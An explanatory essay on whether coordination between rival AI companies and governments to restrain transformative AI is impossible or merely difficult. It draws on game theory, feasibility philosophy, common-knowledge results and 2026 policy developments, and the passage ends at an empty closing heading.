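# Is coordination on transformative AI impossible or only difficult?

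## What would companies and states have to coordinate on, and why is it hard?

Coordination on transformative AI means that rival companies and rival governments agree to hold back the most powerful AI together, since few of them are willing to do it alone. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term is defined by the size of the effect, unlike two related terms that are defined by ability. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) for systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, and *superintelligence* usually means something well beyond that. An AI could be transformative without being either, for instance by automating most of the work of designing weapons.

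Companies and states would have to agree on *mutual restraint*, in which each develops AI more slowly or more safely than it otherwise would, on condition that its rivals do the same. Some people think such an agreement is impossible, while others think it is only hard and hasn't been achieved yet. The case for restraint is that racing is dangerous. Developers in a hurry have less time to work out how to keep a system under human control, and according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, so careless developers may well build it first.

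### The parties

A handful of companies build frontier AI. Those in the United States include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers and investors, but the US government can bind all of them with a single law.

Most writers who speak of a race between states mean the United States and China. Unlike companies, these two have no authority above them, which makes their problem different in kind. Their motives also differ, since a company that falls behind loses profit, while a government may fear that its rival will gain a *decisive advantage*, a lead so large that others can no longer resist or catch up.

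Chip makers matter because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised processors. The US government uses this need as leverage. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the US restricts China's access to advanced chips but has allowed some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200. In November 2026 it tightened the rules again to stop Chinese firms from reaching American chips through data centres in third countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

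Other states and developers a little behind the frontier can follow the leaders without matching their spending. Some of these developers publish their models' weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) for anyone to download and modify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a follower can train its own model on a leading model's answers, and that a capable state can probably steal the weights outright. An agreement among the leaders alone would therefore hold back the frontier only until a follower outside the agreement caught up.

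### What they might agree on

The least demanding step rivals could take is to tell each other when something has gone wrong. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up what the White House called a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Such a channel requires each side to give up a little secrecy, but it doesn't slow either side's AI development. Even so, it takes time to set up. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

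Shared safety tests require more of the parties. In a weak form, the parties compare methods. Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In a strong form, developers can't release a model that fails the test. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 for compulsory technical testing of frontier models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of American aircraft. Under that rule, a developer gives up some time and the right to decide for itself when a product is ready.

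A slowdown would let every developer keep building, but limit how fast. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes one version, put forward by Amodei in late November, in which developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

In a verified pause, each party stops development above a set threshold and can check that the others have stopped. A bill before the US Congress would impose a pause within the United States. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Inspectors and courts can verify compliance within one country, but two rival states would have to create joint institutions to do this.

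Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently prohibit superintelligence in the United States and commit the country to seek agreements and export controls that prevent it everywhere else. Both chambers sent the bill to committee, and Sanders has said he will revive it in the new Congress in January 2027.

These steps are ordered by how much the parties would have to give up, which is not quite the order of difficulty. For example, a ban on anything above a set line may be easier to check than a limit on pace, much as a closed road is easier to police than a speed limit.

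Anyone who claims that coordination is impossible needs to specify which of these things they mean. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", but his government has agreed to the incident channel. OpenAI wants limits that rise as safety techniques improve, while Sanders wants a fixed limit. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* rightly calls this gap considerable. Proving that a worldwide ban can't be verified would not show that incident reporting is impossible, and a working hotline is only weak evidence that a pause would hold.

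Amodei wrote in November that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", in the same essay where he asked for a slower pace. Whether coordination is possible and whether it would be good are separate questions. On the second, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that critics such as Doctorow and Horowitz worry that government intervention would mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. A rule that holds everyone near their present level also preserves the present ranking, and new entrants can least afford to comply.

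### Two games

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work. It later cited the competitive disadvantage this created as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be careful without falling behind, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This is a small example of a *collective action problem*, in which each party does what is best for itself given what it expects the others to do, and all of them end up worse off than they could have been by acting together.

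The payoff tables below follow two games from *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Two rivals, A and B, each choose to race or to hold back. Racing uses up one unit. If only one of them races, it takes all ten of the other's units. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

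If B holds back, A gets 9 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −10 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position. The result is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both race and get −1 when both could have held back and got 0.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone, whether or not the outcome is good for anyone. If both parties race, that is an equilibrium here, because a party that stopped by itself would fall from −1 to −10. If both hold back, that is not an equilibrium, because either party could go from 0 to 9 by racing.

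Promises do not help in this game, because A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would keep its word. In fact, that is when A has the most to gain from racing. With these numbers, if an authority imposed a penalty of more than nine units on anyone who raced, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. If the authority caught only half the offenders, the penalty would have to exceed eighteen units. The prisoner's dilemma therefore calls for enforcement, which courts can provide for companies in one country. The United States and China would have to punish each other, although rivals who face each other repeatedly can sometimes do this well enough to keep a bargain going.

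Now change one assumption. Say that if anyone builds the technology there is a 50 per cent chance that it destroys everything, which costs each side its ten units whether or not it took part. If the technology turns out safe, the first game's payoffs apply. The expected payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

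If B races, A still prefers to race, since −6 is better than −10. But if B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, since 0 is better than −1. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both race and one where both hold back, and the second is better for everybody. This is called a *stag hunt*, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

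In a stag hunt, each side will keep a bargain without enforcement if it has *assurance*, meaning good reason to expect that its rival will hold back too. But it may need a lot of assurance. If A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B will hold back, holding back and racing both have an expected payoff of −2 for A. Below 80 per cent, A should race, even though A wants the same outcome as B and may think that B will probably cooperate.

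The two tables show the same game at different levels of danger. With Grace's numbers, racing is best whatever the rival does if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent. Between 45 and 90 per cent, the game is a stag hunt. Above 90 per cent, racing is a mistake even against a rival that races. Grace stresses that the parameters are made up, so the percentages are not estimates of the real thresholds. They do show that "it's an arms race" is a claim about how large the risks and payoffs are, which people tend to assume without checking. The tables also somewhat favour racing, because they count being conquered as as bad as being destroyed.

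Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in a much richer model, in which two firms can choose any speed from a complete stop to a full race. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing can both be equilibria, and at high risk pacing is the only one.

### Which game is it?

Those who think the prisoner's dilemma fits usually start from rivalry between states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is a positive number that measures the intensity of the rivalry. A country that pauses alone then loses security for as long as its rival continues. That seems right, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires that both countries end up worse off if they race than if they both pause. If both advance by the same amount, each one's security changes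 by 1 − ψ times that amount, so by this measure racing leaves both less secure if ψ is above 1 and more secure if it is below 1. The paper attributes the loss from racing to the safety that both sides give up for speed.

In each round of the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe play earns a player the most points whatever the other player does. Two unsafe players also earn 2 points each, while two safe players earn only 1 each. In this kind of game, which game theorists call *Deadlock*, the players race because they both prefer a race. A dilemma appears only when one counts the risk of disaster that unsafe players accumulate over the whole contest. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so mutual racing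 becomes the worse outcome once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the payoffs behind the prisoner's dilemma. They first grant advocates of racing a table in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1, because a race raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too. They lower racing alone to 3, because rivals can steal, copy or sabotage, so the first to build AGI may not get a decisive advantage. Racing alone is now worth no more than mutual restraint, so a side gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. They also expect cooperation to bring additional benefits, and any such benefit would turn the game into a stag hunt.

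The second step is the weak point. An advocate of racing who is confident that the winner takes all will restore the 4, and nobody can yet determine by observation whether the first AGI would confer that kind of power. The paper takes no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its opponent would race no matter what. It argues that no such certainty exists, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

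Different steps may also be different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This classification is a design choice, not a finding, but it is plausible. A laboratory might gain a great deal by secretly training through a pause, but it gains little by secretly skipping a test that all its rivals run if the test catches failures that would hurt the laboratory itself.

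### When the obstacle is structural

A *structural barrier* is an obstacle that comes from the parties' incentives, information and options, and that would remain if the leaders were replaced. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, he told Xi that the two of them would never have a problem as long as they were in charge. That goodwill is not structural, because a successor could end it. The new chip controls arrived the same week, even though relations between the two governments were the warmest they had been in some time. This suggests an obstacle that does not depend on how well the leaders get along.

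The prisoner's dilemma is a structural barrier in this sense, because a more honest leader who cares about the same outcomes faces the same payoffs. It is less clear whether the stag hunt is one. Distrust of a particular government may fade when that government changes, but if neither side can see what goes on inside the other's data centres, both will still lack assurance under new governments.

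*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a single-author working paper written with AI assistance, makes the most explicit argument that AI development faces a barrier of this kind. Dasdan names five conditions that together make a "structural tragedy": there are several independent actors; each chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and defecting harms the others; defecting pays better whatever the others do; everyone would still prefer universal cooperation to universal defection; and structural barriers make enforcement difficult. Dasdan concludes that AI meets all five.

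Few people would dispute the number of actors or the harm they can do to each other. The yes-or-no choice is a simplification, since a developer can slow down without stopping. The condition that defection is always the better choice holds in the first table above but not in the second, so whether Dasdan's diagnosis is right depends on how large the danger is and what the winner gets. The last condition, that enforcement is difficult, does not show that it is impossible, because even a structural barrier can be removed if the parties find new ways to monitor or penalise each other.

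## What does it mean to call coordination impossible?

People who call coordination on AI impossible may be making any of four claims, and evidence against one is not always evidence against the others.

The strongest claim is that an agreement is logically or physically impossible. A treaty requiring each of two countries to own more chips than the other would be logically impossible, however much the countries trusted each other.

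Others mean that an agreement would be *unstable*. The parties could sign it, but at least one of them would gain by breaking it, so it would not be an equilibrium. Mutual restraint in a prisoner's dilemma without enforcement is an example.

An agreement may also be *out of reach in time*. Suppose two governments would keep a treaty, but need ten years to build the inspectorate, and the technology arrives in five. Calling coordination impossible in this sense relies on a forecast of diplomacy and a forecast of AI, and either could be wrong.

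Finally, an agreement may be *impossible under current conditions*, meaning it will not happen while certain facts stay as they are. This is the easiest of the four claims to defend, and listeners learn very little from it until the speaker lists those facts. The facts may be lasting or temporary, just as a road may be impassable because its bridge has collapsed or because of rush-hour traffic.

### Hard and soft constraints

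In *Political Feasibility* (2012), the political philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith treat feasibility as a relation between agents, the actions open to them, the outcome they want and the historical context. The question "Is a pause feasible?" is therefore incomplete until it specifies all four, as in "Could the American and Chinese governments bring about a pause by negotiating one before 2030?"

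They propose two tests of feasibility. Under the first, which is categorical, an outcome is infeasible if it conflicts with a *hard constraint*, a limit that no effort can remove, such as a law of logic or physics. The second is comparative and applies to outcomes that pass the first. It assesses how probable success is given the *soft constraints*, which make success less likely but can change over time, such as an institution or a habit of distrust.

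It is hard to say whether a claim that restraint is unstable means coordination is impossible or only difficult. Given the payoffs, it follows logically that restraint is not an equilibrium, but the payoffs depend on the penalties for cheating, what each side can observe, and how dangerous the technology is. Penalties and monitoring can change, and new evidence can change what people believe about the danger.

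Soft constraints can still prevent coordination. Distrust that would take fifty years to fade is a soft constraint, but it would still block any treaty that had to be in force within ten. Feasibility in this comparative sense depends on the deadline. Southwood's example in *The feasibility issue* is that the Australian government could more feasibly close its offshore processing centres for asylum seekers within a year than within a week.

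### Who does the trying?

The probability that somebody will do something is a poor measure of whether they can. Southwood points out that Australia could invade Tuvalu, even though it is virtually certain that it won't. In 2007 Brennan and Southwood proposed defining feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying", a definition that *Feasibility* (2016) quotes. By this test, the Australian government can resettle refugees in Australia, because it would succeed if it tried, even though it is strongly disposed not to. It cannot eradicate recreational drugs, because it would fail however hard it tried.

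Under this test, a single AI developer can pause, and OpenAI did so in September 2026. But the test has a known weakness, which Southwood illustrates by imagining that the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a phobia of jellyfish that he cannot bring himself to enter the water where somebody is drowning. The rescue counts as feasible because Phelps would succeed if he tried, even though there is no prospect that he will try. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* makes the general objection that an analysis that assumes the agents try will miss whatever stops them from trying. Those obstacles may matter most for AI. Washington and Beijing could probably slow their own developers if both tried, but it is harder to say whether either would try.

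With two governments, there is also no single agent that can try to coordinate. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, describes a case in which four furniture removers drop a piano on a child, and lifting the piano takes all four. She argues that one of them, Kewa, cannot have a duty to lift the piano, because he can't lift it alone. He doesn't have an unconditional duty to lift his quarter of it either, since the other three may run away. His duty is to lift his share if he believes the others will lift theirs, and to try to persuade them to. On her account, their firm can be to blame for leaving the child trapped even if none of its members is.

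The removers already belong to a firm, but four strangers on the stairs would first have to form a group, which none of them can do alone. In Lawford-Smith's analysis, each stranger would have to believe that the others will join, so the same problem arises one step earlier. The regress stops only when somebody believes that the others will do their part.

OpenAI and the US government resemble the firm, because each has a way of reaching a decision and acting on it. "The United States and China" resemble the strangers, and "humanity" even more so. *What 'We'?* (Lawford-Smith, 2015) argues that writers are wrong to assign obligations to uncoordinated groups. "We must pause AI" is open to that objection, and "we can't pause AI" has a similar fault, because it is unclear in both sentences who "we" are. Breaking the claim down into what each government can do does not fully solve the problem.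 Southwood notes that even if every member of a group can do its part, they may still be unable to work together.

Suppose, setting this difficulty aside, that both sides tried to hold back and kept trying. In both of Grace's games they would end up with 0 each, which is better than a race, so mutual restraint passes Brennan and Southwood's test. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, each side would have a reason to stop trying as soon as the other started. A pessimist who thinks restraint is unstable can therefore accept that it is feasible in this sense, and an optimist who replies that the two governments could stop racing tomorrow if they chose has not yet answered the pessimist's objection.

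### Won't and can't

In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) argues that "people can't do that" does not follow from "people will never do that". He counts a person as able to do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. For example, Joe cares so little about his neighbour that he will never try to help her, but he would succeed if he tried, so he is able to help her. Joe might also draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, but he does not have the ability to do so, because trying does not make it likely.

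Estlund then considers people who cannot bring themselves to act. In Plato's ideal city, parents must give up their infants to be raised by the community, and many parents who accepted the principle might still be unable to do it. He argues that even if every human being shared such an incapacity, it would not cancel a requirement of justice.

Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" is a case of "won't". Knowing this may not help a treaty negotiator much. Estlund writes about what justice can require, and he grants that an institutional proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will behave. If every plausible leader of a country would refuse to sign, a forecaster can treat the refusal as settled.

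Whether a government is unwilling or unable to do something affects which remedies could work. Estlund observes that threats and incentives can often overcome what looks like an incapacity of the will. A government that refuses inspectors because of what they would see may accept a method that reveals less, or may accept the inspectors in return for a large enough concession. No concession would help if the government would fail however hard it tried.

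Southwood argues in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* that the function of feasibility claims is to settle which actions are worth deliberating about. If an official calls a treaty costly, colleagues can weigh that against the reasons in favour, whereas calling it infeasible removes it from consideration. A claim of infeasibility ought to require better evidence, because a government that wrongly drops an option will probably not look at it again and discover the mistake.

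### The coordinated attack problem

Computer science has a proof that a certain kind of coordination is impossible. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy in the valley. If both divisions attack at the same time they will win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The two generals can communicate only by messenger, and a messenger may get lost or be caught. Neither general plans to attack without hearing from the other, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

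Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, follow the messages one at a time. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it has arrived, so he will not attack yet. B understands this and sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. Now A knows that B has the plan. But B doesn't know whether his acknowledgement arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it. So A must acknowledge the acknowledgement, and then he doesn't know whether that message arrived. Each delivery adds one layer of knowledge, but whoever sent the last message is always unsure whether it arrived.

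No cleverer exchange of messages will help. The proof is by induction on the number of messages that arrive before the attack:

1. If no messages arrive, B knows nothing of the plan, so zero messages are not enough.
2. Suppose that *k* messages are not enough, but that *k* + 1 are.
3. Whoever sends the last of the *k* + 1 messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
4. The plan guarantees that if one general attacks, both do. The other general must therefore attack even if the last message goes missing.
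5. The last message then makes no difference, so *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts step 2.

The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and that messages which might fail can never create it, even when every messenger gets through.

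Suppose General A accepts a very small risk. He sends ten messengers with the same message and attacks at dawn regardless of any reply. B attacks if at least one messenger arrives. If each messenger has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost, independently of the others, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The theorem is still true, since the generals have no common knowledge and A could still attack alone, but for practical purposes they have solved their problem. Halpern and Moses remark that the generals can achieve a plan that works with high probability, given suitable assumptions about delivery.

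Independence is one of those assumptions, and it can fail. If the enemy holds the only road, ten messengers are no better than one.

*A computer scientist looks at game theory* attributes the impossibility to the fact that the generals' task requires common knowledge and they can't obtain it. Removing either condition makes coordination possible. If the generals had agreed before they parted to attack on the first clear morning, and both could see the sky equally well, they might not need a messenger. Ten messengers are enough if the generals no longer require certainty.

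The theorem does not prove that rivals can't make agreements, because the same reasoning would rule out all agreements. Halpern and Moses show that, strictly speaking, people cannot acquire common knowledge of any new fact, even by hearing it announced in the same room, because they take it in at very slightly different moments. Yet people make agreements every day. Halpern and Moses explain that common knowledge corresponds to absolutely simultaneous action, and that most forms of coordination need something weaker. Two countries can agree to pause AI development, for example, without having to stop in the same second.

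### When a tiny doubt does matter

A small doubt can be enough to ruin a plan. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989), players who know that many messages have arrived still behave quite differently from players who have common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives a numerical version.

Lizzi and Joanna each choose A or B. There is a 51 per cent chance that the situation is ordinary, in which case both get 2 if both choose A. There is a 49 per cent chance that there is an opportunity, in which case both get 2 if both choose B. Anyone who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 4. Anyone who chooses A during an opportunity gets 0. Only Lizzi can see which situation they are in. If there is an opportunity, her computer emails Joanna's, Joanna's computer automatically confirms, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and this goes on until a message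 gets lost. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost.

If Joanna receives nothing, the situation is about 99 per cent likely to be ordinary, so she chooses A. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message and had no reply, either her message or Joanna's confirmation was lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25 per cent, because a confirmation can get lost only if the original message arrived. So Lizzi thinks it slightly more likely than not that Joanna has heard nothing and will choose A. Even if Joanna would choose B after receiving the message, choosing B is worth about −1 to Lizzi and choosing A is worth 0, so Lizzi chooses A.

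Joanna can work this out. If she has received one message and no reply to her confirmation, she too thinks it slightly more likely than not that Lizzi is in the position just described, so she also chooses A. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. On average the computers send a hundred messages before one gets lost, so both women usually know that there is an opportunity, but they still don't take it.

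A 1 per cent risk is enough to make both players choose A because the exchange always ends with a lost message. When it stops, neither player can tell whether her computer's last message or the reply to it was lost, and the odds are close to even however reliable the system is. If the computers send no confirmations, the same payoffs allow both players to choose B, though they may still choose A out of caution. If Lizzi expects Joanna to choose B on receiving her one message, B is worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94 to Lizzi, and Joanna does best by choosing B when the message arrives.

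The reasoning also depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for choosing B alone were 1 instead of 4, Lizzi could rationally choose B given roughly even odds that she wouldn't be alone, and the first step would fail.

These changes may be hard to make in practice. According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's result still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and it extends to groups whose members meet in public but never all together. It may also hold when players can choose whether to communicate.

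Rival AI developers could face either kind of problem. With Grace's numbers for the stag hunt, a side should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 80 per cent likely to do the same. Signals that left each side 99 per cent confident that the other would hold back would be more than enough. But if a process left each side only about 50 per cent confident that the other was satisfied, both would race, even though both preferred restraint.

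### Which kind of impossible do people mean?

An impossibility proof holds only under its assumptions. For the generals, these include a demand for certainty. For Lizzi and Joanna, they include automatic confirmations and a heavy penalty for acting alone. Claims that coordination on AI is impossible seldom come with a proof, but one can still ask what the speaker assumes will stay fixed and how hard it would be to change.

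Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, wrote in 2026 that geopolitics, weak institutions and the imbalance between governments and companies had made cooperation on AI "near impossible". Its summing-up is more careful, calling binding international coordination "difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions". The conditions it holds fixed are these:

| Held fixed | Chatham House's grounds | Kind of obstacle |
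|---|---|---|
| American preferences | The US can regulate its companies at home if it wishes, and currently prefers to shield them | Refusal |
| Chinese preferences | China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to model weights and training processes | Refusal of one method of checking |
| Other states' priorities | Middle powers want access to the technology more than they want strict rules | Refusal, for fear of losing access |
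| Weak institutions | International bodies mostly cannot enforce rules on powerful states, and the UN works by consensus | Soft constraint |
| The imbalance of money and expertise | Industry estimates put large cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion, while the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act | Soft constraint |
| No shared facts or values | Trust in science and government has fallen, and companies control most evaluations of their own models | Soft constraint |

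No obstacle in the table makes coordination strictly impossible. China "cannot" accept third-party access in the sense that it would find the consequences intolerable, and a way to check compliance while keeping the weights private would avoid that objection. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the obstacles together could make a binding treaty very unlikely for now.

The argument about American incentives is the weakest. Chatham House reasons that because the US hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, it has no incentive to constrain them by international agreement. But an American law can't directly restrain a laboratory in China. A US government that feared what Chinese developers might build would have a reason to want a treaty, and might accept limits on its own companies to get one. Chatham House also writes that competition has brought discussions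 of global AI governance to a standstill. That is too strong, because the two governments have agreed to set up an incident channel, though the channel does little to weaken the case against a binding treaty.

Chatham House does not expect the conditions it describes to last forever. It suggests that a durable system may emerge only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly more politically damaging than coordinating. On that view, coordination is possible, but when it happens depends on a crisis.

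In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that institutions for coordinating on AI must be ready before the event that would normally prompt governments to create them. People working in nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness learned to coordinate through decades of experience. Mengesha argues that AI's growing potential for harm and the shorter time to respond make this kind of learning undesirable or infeasible. If this is right, a treaty that only a crisis can produce may come too late.

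Mengesha also calls the coordination gap "structural", but means something weaker than impossible. Preparing for an AI emergency benefits many people while a few organisations bear the cost, so they underinvest. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file advance plans for responding to particular emergencies.

Dasdan's "structural tragedy" is a claim that restraint is unstable. Amodei's description of a stop or pause as "infeasible" is harder to place, because the word could refer to different kinds of obstacle. He may mean that governments would refuse, in which case a change of policy in Washington and Beijing would prove him wrong. If he means that some developers would cheat undetected, proving him wrong would require a better way of catching them.

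## What could show that a problem is impossible and not just unsolved?

Nobody has yet negotiated a pause in frontier AI development. This does not show that a pause is impossible, because one would also expect it if a pause were possible but very hard to arrange.

### Successes and failures

A single success disproves a claim of impossibility. If two rival governments agree to a pause and keep it while each has the means and a motive to cheat, such a pause is possible, however many earlier talks failed. Repeated failures don't prove that a pause is impossible, because the next attempt might succeed. Proving that requires an argument that no attempt can succeed, such as Halpern and Moses's proof about the two generals problem.

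A success refutes a claim of impossibility only if the claim rules that success out. A signed treaty would show that agreement is logically possible, but those who think restraint is unstable expect the parties to sign and then cheat, so signing wouldn't refute their view. Success in another field refutes only general claims. Elinor Ostrom's cases of villagers who looked after shared pastures and fisheries disprove the claim that people always ruin what they share. Grace challenges the claim that somebody always builds a valuable technology by listing some that people have held back out of caution, including geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Grace is guessing at what these technologies were worth, but a single sound example defeats the general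 claim. Such an example doesn't show that rivals can hold back AI, which may offer larger gains to whoever defects.

The talks on banning nuclear tests show how repeated failure can make a solvable problem look impossible. In March 1963 a reporter reminded President Kennedy of "all of the years of failure" at Geneva and asked whether he still had any hope (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). Kennedy said his hopes were "somewhat dimmed", but pointed out that the Soviet Union had accepted the principle of inspection and that the two sides now disagreed only over whether to have seven inspections or three. In June Congressman Craig Hosmer said that begging Moscow for a treaty would "prove fruitless", citing "the entire history of negotiation with the Communists" (The Press, *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed*, 1963). By the end of July the United States,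 Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty.

Hosmer predicted failure because past negotiations had failed, while Kennedy looked at what the two sides still disagreed about. Kennedy was closer to the truth, though the negotiators never agreed on the number of inspections. Instead, they left underground tests, the kind that needed inspecting, out of the treaty.

### How much a failure is worth

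Failed attempts are still evidence that a problem is impossible. Suppose someone thinks a problem is equally likely to be impossible or merely difficult, and that each attempt at a difficult problem has a 10 per cent chance of success. Out of 100 problems of each kind, the first attempt would fail on all the impossible ones and 90 of the difficult ones. After one failure, the probability that the problem is impossible is then 100/190, or about 53 per cent.

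If *p* is the chance of solving a problem that is only difficult in one attempt, the probability that a problem is impossible after *n* failed attempts is 1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

| Failed attempts | Impossible, if difficult problems yield 10% of the time | Impossible, if they yield 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 50% |
| 10 | 74% | 53% |
| 30 | 96% | 57% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% |

Ten failures are fairly strong evidence against the view that attempts to solve a problem succeed one time in ten, but almost no evidence against the view that they succeed one time in a hundred. Few people who call coordination on AI "difficult" say which of these they mean. Someone unsure might start with a 50 per cent chance that coordination is impossible, a 25 per cent chance that attempts succeed one time in ten, and a 25 per cent chance that they succeed one time in a hundred. After ten failures,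 those chances would be 61, 11 and 28 per cent respectively, so the failures count mainly against the view that agreement is fairly easy.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If ten rounds of talks all break down because China won't let outsiders see its model weights, they are more like one attempt than ten, and the right figure is closer to 53 per cent than to 74. The calculation also assumes that the situation stays the same. If engineers invent a way to check compliance without exposing the weights, the ten earlier failures are weak evidence about the eleventh round. New technology can also make cheating easier to hide, in which case even an earlier success would be a poor guide to the next attempt.

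Few people have tried to negotiate a pause between the United States and China, so the years without a treaty are not a long record of failed attempts. The two governments have publicly discussed an incident channel and ways of testing models, which are much smaller steps.

### What to measure instead

Measuring the conditions that determine whether restraint is stable is more informative than counting failed talks. In Grace's prisoner's dilemma, a party gains nine units by racing while its rival holds back. If anyone caught racing lost twelve units as a penalty, holding back would be an equilibrium only if inspectors caught more than 75 per cent of cheats. Rational governments would reject the deal whether inspectors could catch 10 per cent or 70 per cent, so the diplomatic record would look the same in both cases. A trial in which one team hides training runs and another tries to find them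 could distinguish the two cases, and would also give an idea of how much inspectors need to improve.

A trial result might be ten times as likely if the problem is merely difficult as it is if the problem is impossible. By the calculation above, such a result would offset the evidence from about 22 failed attempts if each attempt at a difficult problem had a one-in-ten chance of success, or about 230 if the chance were one in a hundred.

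The size of the gain from cheating matters just as much. If it fell from nine units to four, the same penalty would deter a cheat who had only a one-in-three chance of being caught. A trial can't measure that gain. The speed of detection is easier to study in advance, so better evidence about it could settle part of the dispute.

Grace suspects, as a weak guess, that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as overwhelming. They dismiss a delay if it can't last forever, and a regulation if it won't stop every dangerous project. This tendency would explain why many people who argue that coordination is impossible go from "each side has an incentive to cheat" to "each side will cheat" without asking whether the incentive is larger than the penalty.

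### Claims that no evidence can refute

Both sides can protect their claim from any evidence. An optimist can blame every failure on leaders' lack of political will. A pessimist can dismiss every success as *shallow*, meaning that the agreement made the parties do little that they would not have done anyway.

The test ban was open to that objection from the start. When a reporter asked Kennedy what had changed his mind about a ban, he said that a ban on all tests would have made the American weapons laboratories atrophy, but that under the limited treaty they could carry on underground (American Presidency Project). A critic could fairly conclude that the treaty did little to slow the arms race, though it did stop three rivals from testing in the open air, as all three had done before. The strategist Colin Gray generalized the objection, arguing that arms control is possible only where it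 is hardly needed.

Either excuse may be true in a particular case, but it is a problem when people use it only after they have seen the result. A pessimist can avoid this by stating in advance how deep an agreement would have to be. The US–Chinese incident channel can fairly be called shallow because it slows nobody down. A rule like Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait, applied in both countries, would make the leaders give up something they value. If pessimists would count such a rule as a success, provided both countries kept it, they should say so now. Counting the treaties in force would not answer them, since governments tend to sign agreements they already expect to keep.

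Optimists should make a similar commitment. They might count an attempt as serious if both heads of government back a draft text and the inspectors' methods have worked in trials. If several such attempts failed, optimists would have to become less confident. Changes of leadership also help to test whether political will is the obstacle. If one president refuses to negotiate and the next agrees, it probably was. If successive governments of different parties all refuse, their lack of will more likely comes from incentives they share, which suggests that the obstacle is structural.

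### Beliefs that make themselves true

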